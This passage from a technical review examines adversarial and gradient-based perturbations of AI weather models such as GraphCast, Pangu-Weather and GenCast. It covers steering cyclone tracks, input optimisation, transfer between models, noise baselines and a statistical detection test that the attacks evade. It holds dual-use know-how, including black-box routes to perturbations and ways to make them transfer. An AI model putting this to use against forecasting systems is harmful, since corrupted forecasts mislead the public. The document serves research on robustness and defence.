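Deng and colleagues attacked GraphCast itself by using projected gradient descent to search for an input that would make the model produce the altered forecast. In the first version of their paper, they show one case, a hurricane in late October 2020. They call the storm Delta, but the dates fit Hurricane Zeta. The real track disappeared from the forecast, but the new one only partly followed the target track.

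This goal is hard to meet because the altered maps have a storm drawn into them at 38 successive steps, and GraphCast may not be able to produce that sequence from any input similar to the original. Hakim and Agrawal targeted a single value at a single forecast time, which left the rest of the forecast unconstrained.

In attacks on GraphCast's input reported in a 2026 revision, Cyc-Attack put 64.7% of tracks on target with 23.5% false alarms, compared with 4.0% and 64.0% for ALA. Cyc-Attack's figures would fit 11 and 4 tracks out of 17, so the sample may be small. The attack could change any input value by up to 3 standard deviations, which is about 60 K for temperature near the ground. This is good evidence that an attacker can steer GraphCast's storm tracks by changing its input, but not that a perturbation the size of ordinary background error would be enough.

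### Blurred storms at full resolution

Froelich and Engelke attacked Operational GraphCast, a version adapted to start from ECMWF's operational data, on its full 0.25-degree grid. They followed the approach of *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025), which used it to make a heat wave more extreme. Standard attacks controlled the cyclones' tracks, but temperature, geopotential and wind varied less sharply from place to place than in a real storm. The attacks worsened GraphCast's usual blurring.

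The only published account appears to be a poster abstract from a geoscience conference in May 2026. It gives no perturbation budget, number of storms or measure of the blurring.

AI models blur storms because developers train them to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm adds 20 m/s to the wind at one of two neighbouring points, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one point has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 m/s at both points always has an error of 200. Training therefore rewards a model for predicting a weak, spread-out storm whenever the position is uncertain.

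A forecaster might not find such a storm suspicious, since AI models often get the track right and the strength wrong even without an attack. *Learning to Advect* (2026) reports this pattern for the PARADIS model, which predicted five-day cyclone tracks well but had more trouble with central pressure. The blur would be easier to notice next to other forecasts, for example if a two-day forecast looked as smooth as a seven-day one usually does, or if the storm was much fuzzier than in the run six hours earlier. Someone who sees only the track would have no such clue, unless the storm became so weak that the tracker lost it.

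The model's general smoothness probably doesn't explain all of the blurring. Froelich and Engelke repeated the attack on a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned with a different loss to restore fine detail. This version normally gives much sharper forecasts, but the attack still blurred its storms. One possible reason is that the perturbed input is unlike anything in the training data, which leads the network to produce smooth patterns. Froelich and Engelke are investigating a related idea, the tendency of neural networks to favour broad patterns over fine ones.

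Even if the blur is an artefact, the change of track may be realistic, because large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's track and AI models represent those winds well. Hakim and Agrawal ran their altered starting state in the 1.4-degree and 0.7-degree versions of NeuralGCM, whose learned parts were trained separately. The storm arrived within one coarse grid cell of its position in the coarse model, with a pressure of 927 to 929 hPa and sharper temperature contrasts. The track therefore didn't depend on the coarse model's lack of detail, although all three versions share a design and learned from ERA5. The WRF runs by Pu and colleagues are stronger evidence that such track changes are realistic, and they used perturbations only about as large as normal analysis errors.

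Nobody appears to have run Froelich and Engelke's altered states in a physics-based model to see whether the storm follows the false track with a sharp core.

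## Gradient experiments by meteorologists on GraphCast, and their transfer to Pangu-Weather

Meteorologists compute small changes to GraphCast's input the same way attackers do, but their target is usually the weather that actually followed, as recorded in ERA5, rather than a false storm track. They do this to learn how much of a failed forecast's error came from the initial condition. The method can't improve tomorrow's forecast, because the target isn't available until the weather has happened. The experiments cover hundreds of start times, many more than the attacks on GraphCast's cyclone tracks, and are the fullest evidence on how the model responds to changes along its gradient.

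### Repairing a forecast of the 2021 heat wave

In late June 2021, a stationary ridge of high pressure brought record heat to the Pacific Northwest, including 49.6 °C in Lytton, Canada. The event is not in GraphCast's training data. When Vonich and Hakim (2024) started the one-degree version from ERA5 ten days before the peak, it forecast a trough of low pressure over the region instead of the ridge, and temperatures only slightly above normal.

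They then kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted its two input states to reduce the forecast error. In each of up to 100 iterations, they ran the ten-day forecast, measured its squared error against ERA5 with GraphCast's training loss, backpropagated that error to the inputs, and updated the inputs with Adam. One version of the search used the error over the whole globe, and another used only the error in a box around the Pacific Northwest.

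The regional search cut the day-ten error in the box by over 90%, and the global search cut it by about 85%. The resulting forecasts both included the ridge, with temperatures more than 25 °C above the June average.

The changes were small. In the global search, the median temperature change was 0.05 K and the largest was 0.81 K. For the west-east wind, the median was 0.04 m/s and the largest was 0.77 m/s. Vonich and Hakim describe these changes as similar in size to observation errors and to analysis errors (the errors that remain in the initial condition after data assimilation).

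The search had no perturbation budget, but its step size and number of iterations limited how far the inputs could change. Adam moves each value by roughly the step size at each iteration, so 100 steps of 0.001 can shift a value by about 0.1 standard deviations if the inputs were normalised. For temperature near the ground, that is about 2 K, and the largest change there was 0.98 K. The experiment therefore shows that changes of this size are enough, but not that they would have stayed this small in a longer search.

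Vonich and Hakim also ran Pangu-Weather from the altered state, after interpolating it to a finer grid. Pangu-Weather takes only one input state, so they used the later of the two. Pangu-Weather's original forecast had the same false trough. From the altered state, it forecast a slightly weak ridge, with temperatures 3 to 5 °C too low over eastern Washington and Oregon. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the changes mostly corrected errors in ERA5, since a fix for GraphCast's own faults should not help a different network.

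They also removed fine detail from the changes and ran Pangu-Weather again. Keeping only features larger than about 3 degrees made little difference. With a cut-off of about 6 degrees, the ridge was weaker, but the forecast was still much better than the original. The improvement therefore did not depend on grid-scale noise, which is where an artefact of the network would be most likely. (The paper puts the share of components removed by the 3-degree filter at over 99%. That fits Pangu-Weather's fine grid, but the changes came from a one-degree grid, and the filter removed about 89% of what such a grid can hold.)

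ECMWF's physics-based ensemble provides further evidence that the correction was real in this case. One member, started about 11 days ahead, forecast the heat wave very well, so ordinary uncertainty in the initial condition was enough to turn a bad forecast into a good one.

### Two forecasts a day for a year

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020. They began each search with a two-day forecast and extended it three days at a time, because the gradient is hard to follow if the search starts with a long forecast.

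After a 14-day search, the day-ten error was 86% lower on average, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the search to 32 days. They judged these forecasts by the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow. The forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness until day 27.5 and had some detectable skill until day 33, whereas meteorologists have generally put the limit at about two weeks.

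The forecasts kept about as much variation as ERA5 for most variables, so blurring doesn't explain the lower squared error.

The changes varied from one start time to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.33 K for temperature at 850 hPa and 5 m for the 500 hPa height. Averaged over the year, they added moisture and rising motion near the equator and dried the subtropics, where air sinks. This strengthened the Hadley circulation, the overturning flow between those regions. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so this part of the change looks like a real correction.

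However, adding the average change to every initial condition lowered the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each start time, which have no such independent support. Maps of how much the changes varied also show a faint outline of GraphCast's internal mesh, so part of the pattern must come from the network rather than the atmosphere.

Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved much less than they had for the heat wave, and some got worse. The improvement peaked on day four, when the altered states cut squared error by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. This time, Vonich and Hakim concluded that the changes were a mixture of corrections to ERA5 and compensation for GraphCast's own errors. They added that Pangu-Weather was at a disadvantage because it received only one of the two altered states, has no input for vertical velocity or rainfall, and needed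 interpolated data.

### Is this an adversarial attack?

Vonich and Hakim consider the objection that their search amounts to an adversarial attack on GraphCast. One of their replies is that attacks maximise a loss, while their method minimises one. However, only untargeted attacks maximise a loss, and their search works like a targeted attack, which minimises one.

The meteorologists' better argument is the length of the target. A single initial condition has to lead the model through 56 successive weather states, whereas an attack on the wind over one city constrains almost nothing else. They also found that every search levelled off at a similar error, even with ten times as many iterations. That shows the search is reliable, but a search that exploited a flaw in the network could level off too.

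They also repeated 12 of the searches with MERRA-2, NASA's reconstruction of past weather, as both the starting point and the target. The error fell by at least as much as with ERA5, so the gain doesn't depend on evaluating GraphCast against its training data. But MERRA-2 and ERA5 disagree with each other, and the search could bring GraphCast's forecasts closer to either one, so the check doesn't show that the changes brought the initial condition closer to the true weather.

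### Correcting the model instead of the input

In their November 2026 paper, Vonich and Hakim tested whether changing GraphCast's weights could improve a forecast as much as changing its input. If it can, a large improvement from changing the input is weak evidence that the input was wrong.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a trained network. Each weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, becomes

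W + (α/√r) BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant. Only A and B change during the search. For a 500 × 500 matrix and r = 1, this means adjusting 1,000 numbers instead of 250,000. Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate correction for each of 36 start times in 2017 and left the initial condition alone.

With 90,112 adjustable numbers, the correction cut the day-ten error by 86%, about as much as changing the 10.8 million input values did for the same dates. Adjusting a single matrix of 1,536 numbers cut it by 71%. A ten-day forecast contains about 216 million values, so a correction this small cannot have stored the correct forecast. Apparently, a small correction repeated at every step is enough to steer the forecast. This weakens the argument from 56 successive states, because following a long sequence closely takes far fewer adjustable numbers than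 one would expect.

They then adjusted the input and the weights together, minimising

forecast error + λ₁ · (size of input change) + λ₂ · (size of weight change) + μ · (roughness of input change)

The roughness term penalises differences between neighbouring grid points. GraphCast removes much of the fine-scale noise from its input in the first step, so this noise hardly affects the forecast error and can build up during the search. The earlier studies did not penalise size or roughness.

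Vonich and Hakim varied λ₁ and λ₂ to control how much of the correction went into GraphCast's weights and how much into its input. The error in the 500 hPa height over ten days fell by 74% with nearly all of the correction in the weights, by 77% with nearly all of it in the input, and by up to about 80% at settings in between. The forecast error alone therefore can't show whether it came from the input or the model.

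Pangu-Weather received only the input changes. As the search moved from equal penalties to changing only the inputs, the gain from those changes rose from 29% to 75% in GraphCast but only from 8% to 13% in Pangu-Weather. Most of the added gain in GraphCast did not transfer to Pangu-Weather.

### Pangu-Weather as a referee

To separate errors in the input from errors in GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the input at each iteration only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's forecast, they changed GraphCast's weights instead. In the first stage of the search, 17% of the proposed updates went into the input and 45% into the weights, and the rest were of no use.

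The table shows how much the same input changes improved each model's forecasts in the two multi-date studies. In the 2017 rows, GraphCast runs without its weight correction.

| Start times | Measure | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 732 in 2020 | Squared error, day 4 | 62% | 21% |
| 36 in 2017, no referee | Root-mean-square error, days 1–10 | 79% | 14% |
| 36 in 2017, with referee | Root-mean-square error, days 1–10 | 31% | 21% |

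(A 21% cut in squared error is a cut of about 11% in root-mean-square error, so the first two results for Pangu-Weather are close.)

With the referee, the new input improved the two models by similar amounts. With both the new input and the weight correction, GraphCast kept most of its original improvement, and its error fell by 75%.

Pangu-Weather's rise from 14% to 21% does not come from an independent test, because Vonich and Hakim scored the result on the same model, dates and variable that they had used to select the changes. A third model would give a fairer test. The referee may also help mainly by stopping the search early. When they stopped the ordinary search at its best point for Pangu-Weather, it beat the refereed search on half of the dates. With more iterations, the ordinary search could eventually make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse while GraphCast's kept improving, which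 is strong evidence that the later iterations fit the initial condition to GraphCast rather than to the atmosphere.

The weight corrections may be overfitted as well. Applied without its matching input change, the refereed correction improved GraphCast's forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by day five, so it does not improve the model in general. Vonich and Hakim call the correction a possible "potent reservoir for overfitting". When they allowed a different weight correction for each forecast day, the ten-day error fell by 87%, compared with 76% for a single correction. They write that they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, which makes them less sure of their earlier conclusion about predictability beyond 30 days.

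### Making a heat wave worse

The same method can also push a forecast beyond what happened. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca looked for a hotter version of the 2021 heat wave, to estimate how bad such an event could get. They used the 2.8-degree version of NeuralGCM. They minimised

β · T_ref / T̄ + Σ λᵢ · (Δxᵢ / x_ref,ᵢ)²

where T̄ is the average temperature near the surface in the region over the last five days of an 11-day forecast, and Δxᵢ is the change to input variable i. The first term falls as the region gets hotter, and the second keeps the changes small.

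After 75 iterations, the peak temperature reached 38.9 °C. The heat wave was 3.7 °C more intense than in the most extreme member of a 75-member ensemble. The extra heat came with a stronger ridge and larger planetary waves, as in real heat waves. Near-surface wind and humidity stayed within the ensemble's range. A 1.4-degree version of the model gave a similar result.

The input changes reached 5 K for temperature and 8 m/s for wind, much larger than in the GraphCast studies. Whittaker and Di Luca point out that the ensemble members differed from their average by up to 7.6 K and 12.7 m/s. This comparison is generous because it uses the largest deviation of any member.

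NeuralGCM's equations of motion make artefacts less likely than in a pure neural network, but don't rule them out. Whittaker and Di Luca did not test the altered states in a conventional weather model, though they recommend doing so. They also cite an experiment by Fischer and colleagues, who added random noise to the starting states of 500 climate simulations and produced a heat wave up to 2.9 °C hotter than in the original simulation. A considerably hotter event therefore seems physically possible, though the two studies measured the increase differently.

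### Reducing rain with guided sampling

In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) studied whether people could weaken a downpour by changing the atmosphere beforehand. A perturbation that only exploits a flaw in GenCast would be useless for this, so they looked for physically plausible ones.

Their method works inside GenCast's sampling process. At each of the 20 refinement stages except the last, it estimates how the current draft Ẑ of the state 12 hours ahead would affect rainfall in the target region another 12 hours later, and shifts the draft to reduce it:

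Z̃ = Ẑ − λ ∇L

L is the average forecast rainfall in the region, and λ sets the strength of the shift. The remaining stages then refine the shifted draft, which tends to bring it back towards states like those in the training data. The perturbation is the difference between the states produced with and without these shifts, and covers only temperature and wind.

Ueyama and colleagues compared this method with the attack by Imgrund and colleagues on all 219 extreme rainfall events they found in data for 2022. The attack removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target region, while guided sampling removed 31% to 85%, depending on λ. Even at its strongest, guided sampling disturbed the forecast for the rest of the world less than a quarter as much as the attack did.

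In examples from India and Mozambique, the attack removed the forecast rain without increasing it anywhere nearby. Guided sampling moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, which is more like what a physical change would do. The attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, while guided sampling concentrated its changes at the low and middle levels where heavy rain forms.

This contrast is partly unfair to the attack, because its perturbations were larger than those from guided sampling at every setting, and larger perturbations would disturb the forecast more. Ueyama and colleagues also found that guided sampling kept GenCast's internal activations closer to normal, but a method that works through GenCast's own sampling process could be expected to do this.

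(They set the attack's limit to 0.07 in normalised units, following the original code. If the unit is the standard deviation of the background error, this supports the 7% interpretation of the noise limit in the GenCast attack.)

Transfer to GraphCast is a better test, but only three example cases have been published. Guided sampling reduced GraphCast's rain forecast in India and Brazil and partly reduced it in Japan. The attack, which makes no attempt at physical realism, also worked in India and Brazil but had too little effect in Japan. Transfer alone therefore does not prove that a perturbation is realistic. Ueyama and colleagues have not yet tried their perturbations in a physics-based model, and they warn that such a model might quickly damp any change that is out of balance.

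### Real errors or faults of the model

In a different network, gradients did point to places where better data would improve the forecast. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, used gradients to compute how the mid-latitude forecast error of their ConvCastNet model depended on its initial condition. They also replaced parts of the running forecast with ERA5 data and checked whether the rest improved. Both methods showed that the tropics had almost no influence on mid-latitude forecasts. Correcting the stratosphere or the lowest layer of the atmosphere helped considerably. The agreement shows that the gradients describe the network's behaviour well, but not that the atmosphere behaves the same way, because both methods rely on the same network.

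The states optimised for GraphCast probably correct some real errors in ERA5 and also contain changes that help only GraphCast. The large-scale patterns, the stronger Hadley circulation and the improved heat-wave forecast in Pangu-Weather suggest that some of the changes are real corrections. But the states helped Pangu-Weather less than GraphCast, and Pangu-Weather's forecasts could get worse as the search went on, which suggests that much of the 86% improvement is specific to GraphCast.

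It is tempting to divide 21% by 62% and conclude that a third of the correction is real. This doesn't follow, because Pangu-Weather's original forecast had different errors. Suppose that an altered initial condition shifts both forecasts by exactly the same amount and moves GraphCast's forecast 38% of the way to the truth. GraphCast's squared error then falls by 62%, since (1 − 0.38)² ≈ 0.38. If the two original errors are equally large and have a correlation of c, Pangu-Weather's squared error becomes

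1 + 0.38² − 2 × 0.38 × c

times its original value. For c = 0.47 this is 0.79, which is a reduction of 21%. The published figures would therefore fit even if Pangu-Weather responded to the change exactly as GraphCast did. The real fraction could also be lower than a third, because both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its errors.

The transfer figures measure how much a perturbation computed on GraphCast reduces Pangu-Weather's error, but an attacker needs to know how far it moves the forecast in the intended direction. The figures show that the two models' responses partly overlap, but not by how much. An attacker could also use the referee method and keep only the changes that work on several models.

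Vonich and Hakim suggest running the optimised states in a physics-based model as future work. Pu and colleagues ran their FuXi perturbations in such a model, and for Typhoon Chanthu these grew faster than random noise at every perturbation size they tried. But fast growth alone does not show whether the changes to GraphCast's input correct real errors.

### No direct attack on Pangu-Weather

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a gradient attack on Pangu-Weather itself. The published attacks target GenCast, GraphCast, FourCastNet and the smaller CLCRN. Arif and colleagues mention Pangu-Weather only as related work.

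One reason may be that Pangu-Weather's official release can run forecasts but does not support automatic differentiation. Vonich and Hakim cite this limitation to explain why they used Pangu-Weather to check their results instead of optimising both models together. The obstacle is modest, because the weights are public and someone could rebuild the network in software that computes gradients.

Winkler and Denhard came closest to a direct experiment. Without gradients or an adjoint model, they found perturbations that grow from the start of the forecast in Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network. Their method searches for fast growth and cannot steer the forecast towards a result an attacker has chosen.

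## Experiments with random noise and with naturally growing errors

A perturbation that moves a forecast storm is notable only if ordinary errors of the same size would not have moved it. Several groups have perturbed the input of AI weather models without using gradients, and their results provide a baseline that most attack papers lack.

### Noise in a hurricane forecast

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNetv2, a successor to FourCastNet with 73 variables on a 0.25-degree grid, in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*. They added independent Gaussian noise to every value in the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018 and ran an 84-hour forecast from the result. The noise ranged from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation, with 30 runs at each level. They located the storm by its lowest sea-level pressure.

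With up to 10% noise, FourCastNetv2's track error stayed low and steady. The error grew at 20% and above, but at 50% the forecast storm still moved in roughly the right direction. For temperature near the ground, 10% noise is about 2 K and 50% is about 10 K. FourCastNetv2 therefore tolerated random errors larger than an ordinary background error, whereas the attack on GenCast probably needed no more than 7% of the background error. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

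The forecast storm was too weak at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause that fault.

Noise with a non-zero mean had a much worse effect, and the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suspect that the shifted values no longer matched the averages the model uses to standardise its input. A small bias might do no harm, since the experiments tested only large shifts, of at least 2% of each variable's mean. For sea-level pressure, which averages about 1,010 hPa, the smallest shift was about 20 hPa over the whole planet.

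In a second experiment, the input was entirely random, with values scaled to match the range of ERA5. Within 84 hours, most variables had turned into smooth maps that looked like weather, but surface pressure still looked mostly like noise, and relative humidity kept some impossible negative values. Lizerbram and colleagues count the smooth maps as a sign of robustness. The maps are also a danger to forecasters, who can't tell from a believable map that the input was meaningless.

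Pathak and colleagues had earlier run 100 forecasts of Hurricane Michael with the original FourCastNet, using noise of 0.3 standard deviations. The average track followed the real storm to landfall in Florida, but the forecasts missed part of its sudden drop in pressure. This test is easier than the one with Florence because eastward and westward errors cancel in an average track.

Neither result is strong evidence about other models, because FourCastNetv2 uses the SFNO design. In the comparison of long forecasts described earlier, SFNO tended to remove white noise, while similar noise severely disturbed GraphCast and AIFS.

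### Finding growing errors without gradients

Random noise is a weak baseline because real errors in an initial condition include patterns that grow. Winkler and Denhard looked for the fastest-growing patterns in Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network. Their method for finding these singular vectors, named after the engineer Walter Arnoldi, needs only ordinary forecasts:

1. Choose a random pattern q₁ of length 1. Run the model from X and from X + hq₁, where h sets the size of the perturbation, and compute d₁ = ( g(X + hq₁) − g(X) ) / h.
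2. Measure how much of d₁ lies along q₁, record the number in a small matrix H, and subtract that part. Record the length of the remainder in H too, and scale the remainder to length 1. This gives a new pattern, q₂.
3. Run the model from X + hq₂, subtract the parts of the result that lie along q₁ and q₂, and continue in the same way.
4. After m patterns, compute the singular vectors of H, which has only m rows and columns. Their entries are the weights for combining the patterns into full weather maps.

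The two-variable model used earlier to explain singular vectors shows why this works. Each step adds twice the second variable to the first. Starting from q₁ = (0, 1), the model returns (2, 1), which has a component of 1 along q₁. The remainder is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives q₂ = (1, 0). The model leaves q₂ unchanged, so H has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The leading singular vector of H is (0.92, 0.38), with a growth factor of 2.4. Adding 0.92q₁ and 0.38q₂ gives (0.38, 0.92), which is the fastest-growing perturbation of the original model.

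Two patterns cover every possible direction in this example, but Winkler and Denhard used 96 patterns to explore about 13 million values of wind and temperature north of 35° N, so they could find only an approximation. For every day from December 2024 to February 2025, they started from eight noise patterns at once and repeated the loop 12 times. They set h to 500 in a measure of total energy, or roughly 0.2 m/s for wind and 0.1 K for temperature if the perturbation is spread evenly.

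In a typical case, fewer than a third of the 96 growth factors were above 1, and the largest was much larger than the rest. Perturbations built from the leading singular vectors grew from the start of the forecast. Random noise shrank sharply in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to return to its original size.

The growing patterns were as large as ordinary weather systems. Their temperature changes were concentrated near the ground and their wind changes in the jet streams. When Winkler and Denhard ran the method over the whole globe, the patterns gathered in the mid-latitudes and disappeared from the tropics. After 48 hours, the remaining random noise looked much like the singular vectors had at the start.

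This suggests that the patterns follow real instabilities, which a later thesis, *Singular vectors in machine learning-based weather prediction models* (Gramlich, 2025), supports. Gramlich found that Pangu-Weather's singular vectors closely resemble those of physics-based models and that their changes to different variables are consistent with each other. For Cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in 2010, the singular vectors showed sensitivities similar to those in earlier studies. Gramlich also used singular vectors to start a year of ensemble forecasts. Over Europe, these forecasts had a better probability score than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for near-surface temperature, but scores 8–10% worse for the other variables tested. The ensemble would probably have performed poorly if the singular vectors had mostly exploited faults in the network.

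The method also matters for security because someone with only black-box access, who can submit inputs and read outputs, could use it to find perturbations that disrupt a forecast, though not ones that produce a chosen storm. At 1.4 seconds per run, 97 forecasts take a little over two minutes.

### The missing butterfly effect

In everyday speech, the butterfly effect means that small causes can have large consequences. Meteorologists who study predictability often use the term for the stronger claim that the smaller an initial error is, the faster it grows at first. In that case, each further improvement in the initial conditions adds less forecast time, and the weather becomes unpredictable after about two weeks however good the data are.

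In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. They started five forecasts in each model from slightly different states on 26 June 2021, a day with many thunderstorms over North America. The differences came from ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in its initial condition, either at full size or reduced to a thousandth. They measured the forecasts' spread as the variance of the wind at 300 hPa, about 9 km up.

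With full-size differences, the spread among Pangu-Weather's forecasts shrank somewhat on the first day, then grew about as fast as ICON's and in broadly similar places.

With the tiny differences, ICON's spread shot up within hours, while Pangu-Weather's only tripled in three days. By then Pangu-Weather's spread was five orders of magnitude below ICON's, which means its wind differences were about 300 times too small. Making the perturbation a thousand times smaller made Pangu-Weather's response a thousand times smaller but left its pattern nearly unchanged, and that pattern barely resembled ICON's.

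Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test on Pangu-Weather and five other models. Pangu-Weather and Aurora again showed no fast initial growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM showed some, but it was uniform across the map instead of following areas of rain. In FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when the models ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. The likely cause of this growth is rounding error, which can be larger than such tiny perturbations. After about two days, the spread grew at a similar rate in all the models, including ICON.

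In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied the spread that four probabilistic models, including GenCast, produce from their internal noise. They conclude that these models also reproduce the fast early growth poorly. The clearest evidence comes from NeuralGCM's ensemble version, whose spread at scales of about 400 km started more than ten times too low and stayed too low. The spread of the other three models started near the maximum at that scale, so it had little room to grow. The experiment did not perturb the input, so it is weak evidence about how the models respond to input errors.

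### Why the growth is missing

Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data. No two ERA5 states are close enough to show how a tiny difference grows, because each contains errors a thousand times larger than the test perturbations. The training on average error that blurs storms also contributes in most of these networks. It rewards an average over all the true states the input could represent, and this average barely changes when the input changes slightly.

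In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing butterfly effect instead to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 networks on a simplified system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals did show it, even with the same squared-error loss, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The data came from a simulation with no observation errors, so errors in the training data can't be the only cause.

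Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found a butterfly-like response in Pangu-Weather's own one-hour network, which amplified small perturbations faster than large ones when run continuously. However, its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. The researchers do not claim that this response is the real butterfly effect, and at the smallest scales the spread grew beyond what is physically possible. Still, the damping seems to be part of what makes the 24-hour network accurate.

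This complicates the claim that GraphCast can forecast beyond 30 days. If a network amplifies tiny errors too slowly, a better initial condition will extend its forecasts further than is possible in the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable for estimating the limits of prediction. For the alternative view, they cite an earlier version of the 30-day study, Vonich and Hakim's *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025).

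### Damping and sensitivity in the same model

A model without a butterfly effect can still be sensitive to small changes in its input. Hassanzadeh and colleagues stress that these networks are chaotic, since perturbations of every size grow exponentially. Such a model can damp random noise and still respond strongly to a chosen perturbation, because noise is spread over all directions and perturbations grow in only a few of them.

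Suppose a perturbation doubles every day along one in 256 directions and shrinks to a tenth along the others, and these directions stay the same. Random noise of length 1 then has a part of length 1/16 in the growing directions. The table shows the total length of this noise and the length of an equally large perturbation that starts entirely in a growing direction.

| Day | Random noise | Chosen perturbation |
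|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |

The noise shrinks sharply, turns into the growing pattern and returns to its original size after four days, much as it did in Pangu-Weather. The numbers are invented, so the growth is simpler than in a real model, but the mechanism is the same.

The design of the networks explains much of the damping. Pangu-Weather compresses its input into a much smaller set of internal values, which removes detail that varies from one grid point to the next. For example, averaging independent noise over a block of 16 points cuts its amplitude to a quarter, while a pattern much wider than the block passes through almost unchanged. An attacker doesn't have to know this, because the gradient passes through the same layers. It is close to zero for any pattern they remove, so the search puts the perturbation into other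 patterns.

Pangu-Weather responds almost proportionally to perturbations of very different sizes, which may even help an attacker. This response suggests that a gradient computed at the unaltered state stays accurate for larger perturbations than it would in a model with a butterfly effect.

### What a noise test can rule out

A model that passes a noise test can probably cope with small independent errors, such as those from rounding or many unrelated instruments, but the result does not extend to errors that neighbouring points share. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on Pangu-Weather in which random fields that kept wind and pressure in balance gave better ensemble forecasts than plain Gaussian noise, so the kind of noise matters even without an attacker.

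Tests with random noise give almost no assurance that a model can withstand an attacker, even with many more runs. FourCastNetv2 has about 76 million input values, so in the linear approximation, a perturbation along the gradient changes a chosen output about 8,700 times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same size. The largest change from 30 random perturbations is about twice the typical change, and the largest from a million is about five times the typical change.

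Noise is more useful for judging the attacks. It should match the attack's size, variables and region, which WAAPO's comparison did not do, and include smooth errors like those in ECMWF's uncertainty estimates. White noise is damped so easily that almost any smooth pattern would have a larger effect on the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal's 1,000 randomly perturbed forecasts of Hurricane Fiona come closer to such a baseline than anything in the GenCast or FourCastNet attack papers.

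## Tests of defences

Detecting altered data is the only defence that researchers have tested on AI weather models. The others are still proposals, though a few have been tried on simpler forecasting models.

### The variance test on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often a defender would detect the variance that an attack adds to a weather state. They modelled the natural error as independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_b² and used a chi-square test to check for an increase in variance. They gave the defender a large advantage by assuming that the natural variance never changes and that the defender knows it exactly.

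For each attack, the researchers estimated the noise level at which the forecast just reaches the threshold for extreme weather, and then the chance that the test would flag noise at that level.

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The high rates for the two older methods are partly due to extrapolation. On average, these methods did not reach the wind and rain thresholds within the budget, so Imgrund and colleagues estimated how much more noise the methods would need and ran the tests at that higher level.

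The figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that statistical detection is not a viable defence, because the result depends on how many false alarms the defender accepts and on what the test measures.

### The smallest rise the test can detect

Suppose a state contains n independent errors. Their measured variance, divided by σ_b², averages 1 and varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n). To catch an attack 95% of the time, the test needs a rise in variance of about

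(z + 1.64) × √(2/n)

where z is 1.64 if the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean states and 3.09 if the limit is 0.1%.

| Independent values | Chance variation | Detectable rise, 5% false alarms | Detectable rise, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,160 (one variable at one height) | 0.55% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 million (a whole state) | 0.063% | 0.21% | 0.30% |

The new attack needed a noise level of about 0.08% for wind and temperature. Two interpretations of that figure fit the detection results, and they imply that the variance rises by 0.08% or 0.16%. The test cannot reliably detect either increase, even with 5 million values.

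The paper does not state the false-alarm rate, but it can't have been above 0.20%, since the test flags attacked states at least as often as clean ones. If the defender accepted a false-alarm rate of 5% instead, the same test would catch an attack of average size about 35% or 80% of the time, depending on the reading. With four forecasts a day, a 5% rate would mean one false alarm every five days on average. The 3% detection rate is therefore partly due to a strict setting.

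A real defender would do worse than these calculations suggest. The variance of the background error changes with the weather, and nobody knows it to within 0.1%. Errors at neighbouring points are also correlated, which reduces the number of independent values. If the errors were identical within blocks of 100 values, a whole state would hold only about 50,000 independent values, and the test would be slightly weaker than in the first row of the table. The defender also can't measure the errors directly, because the true state is unknown.

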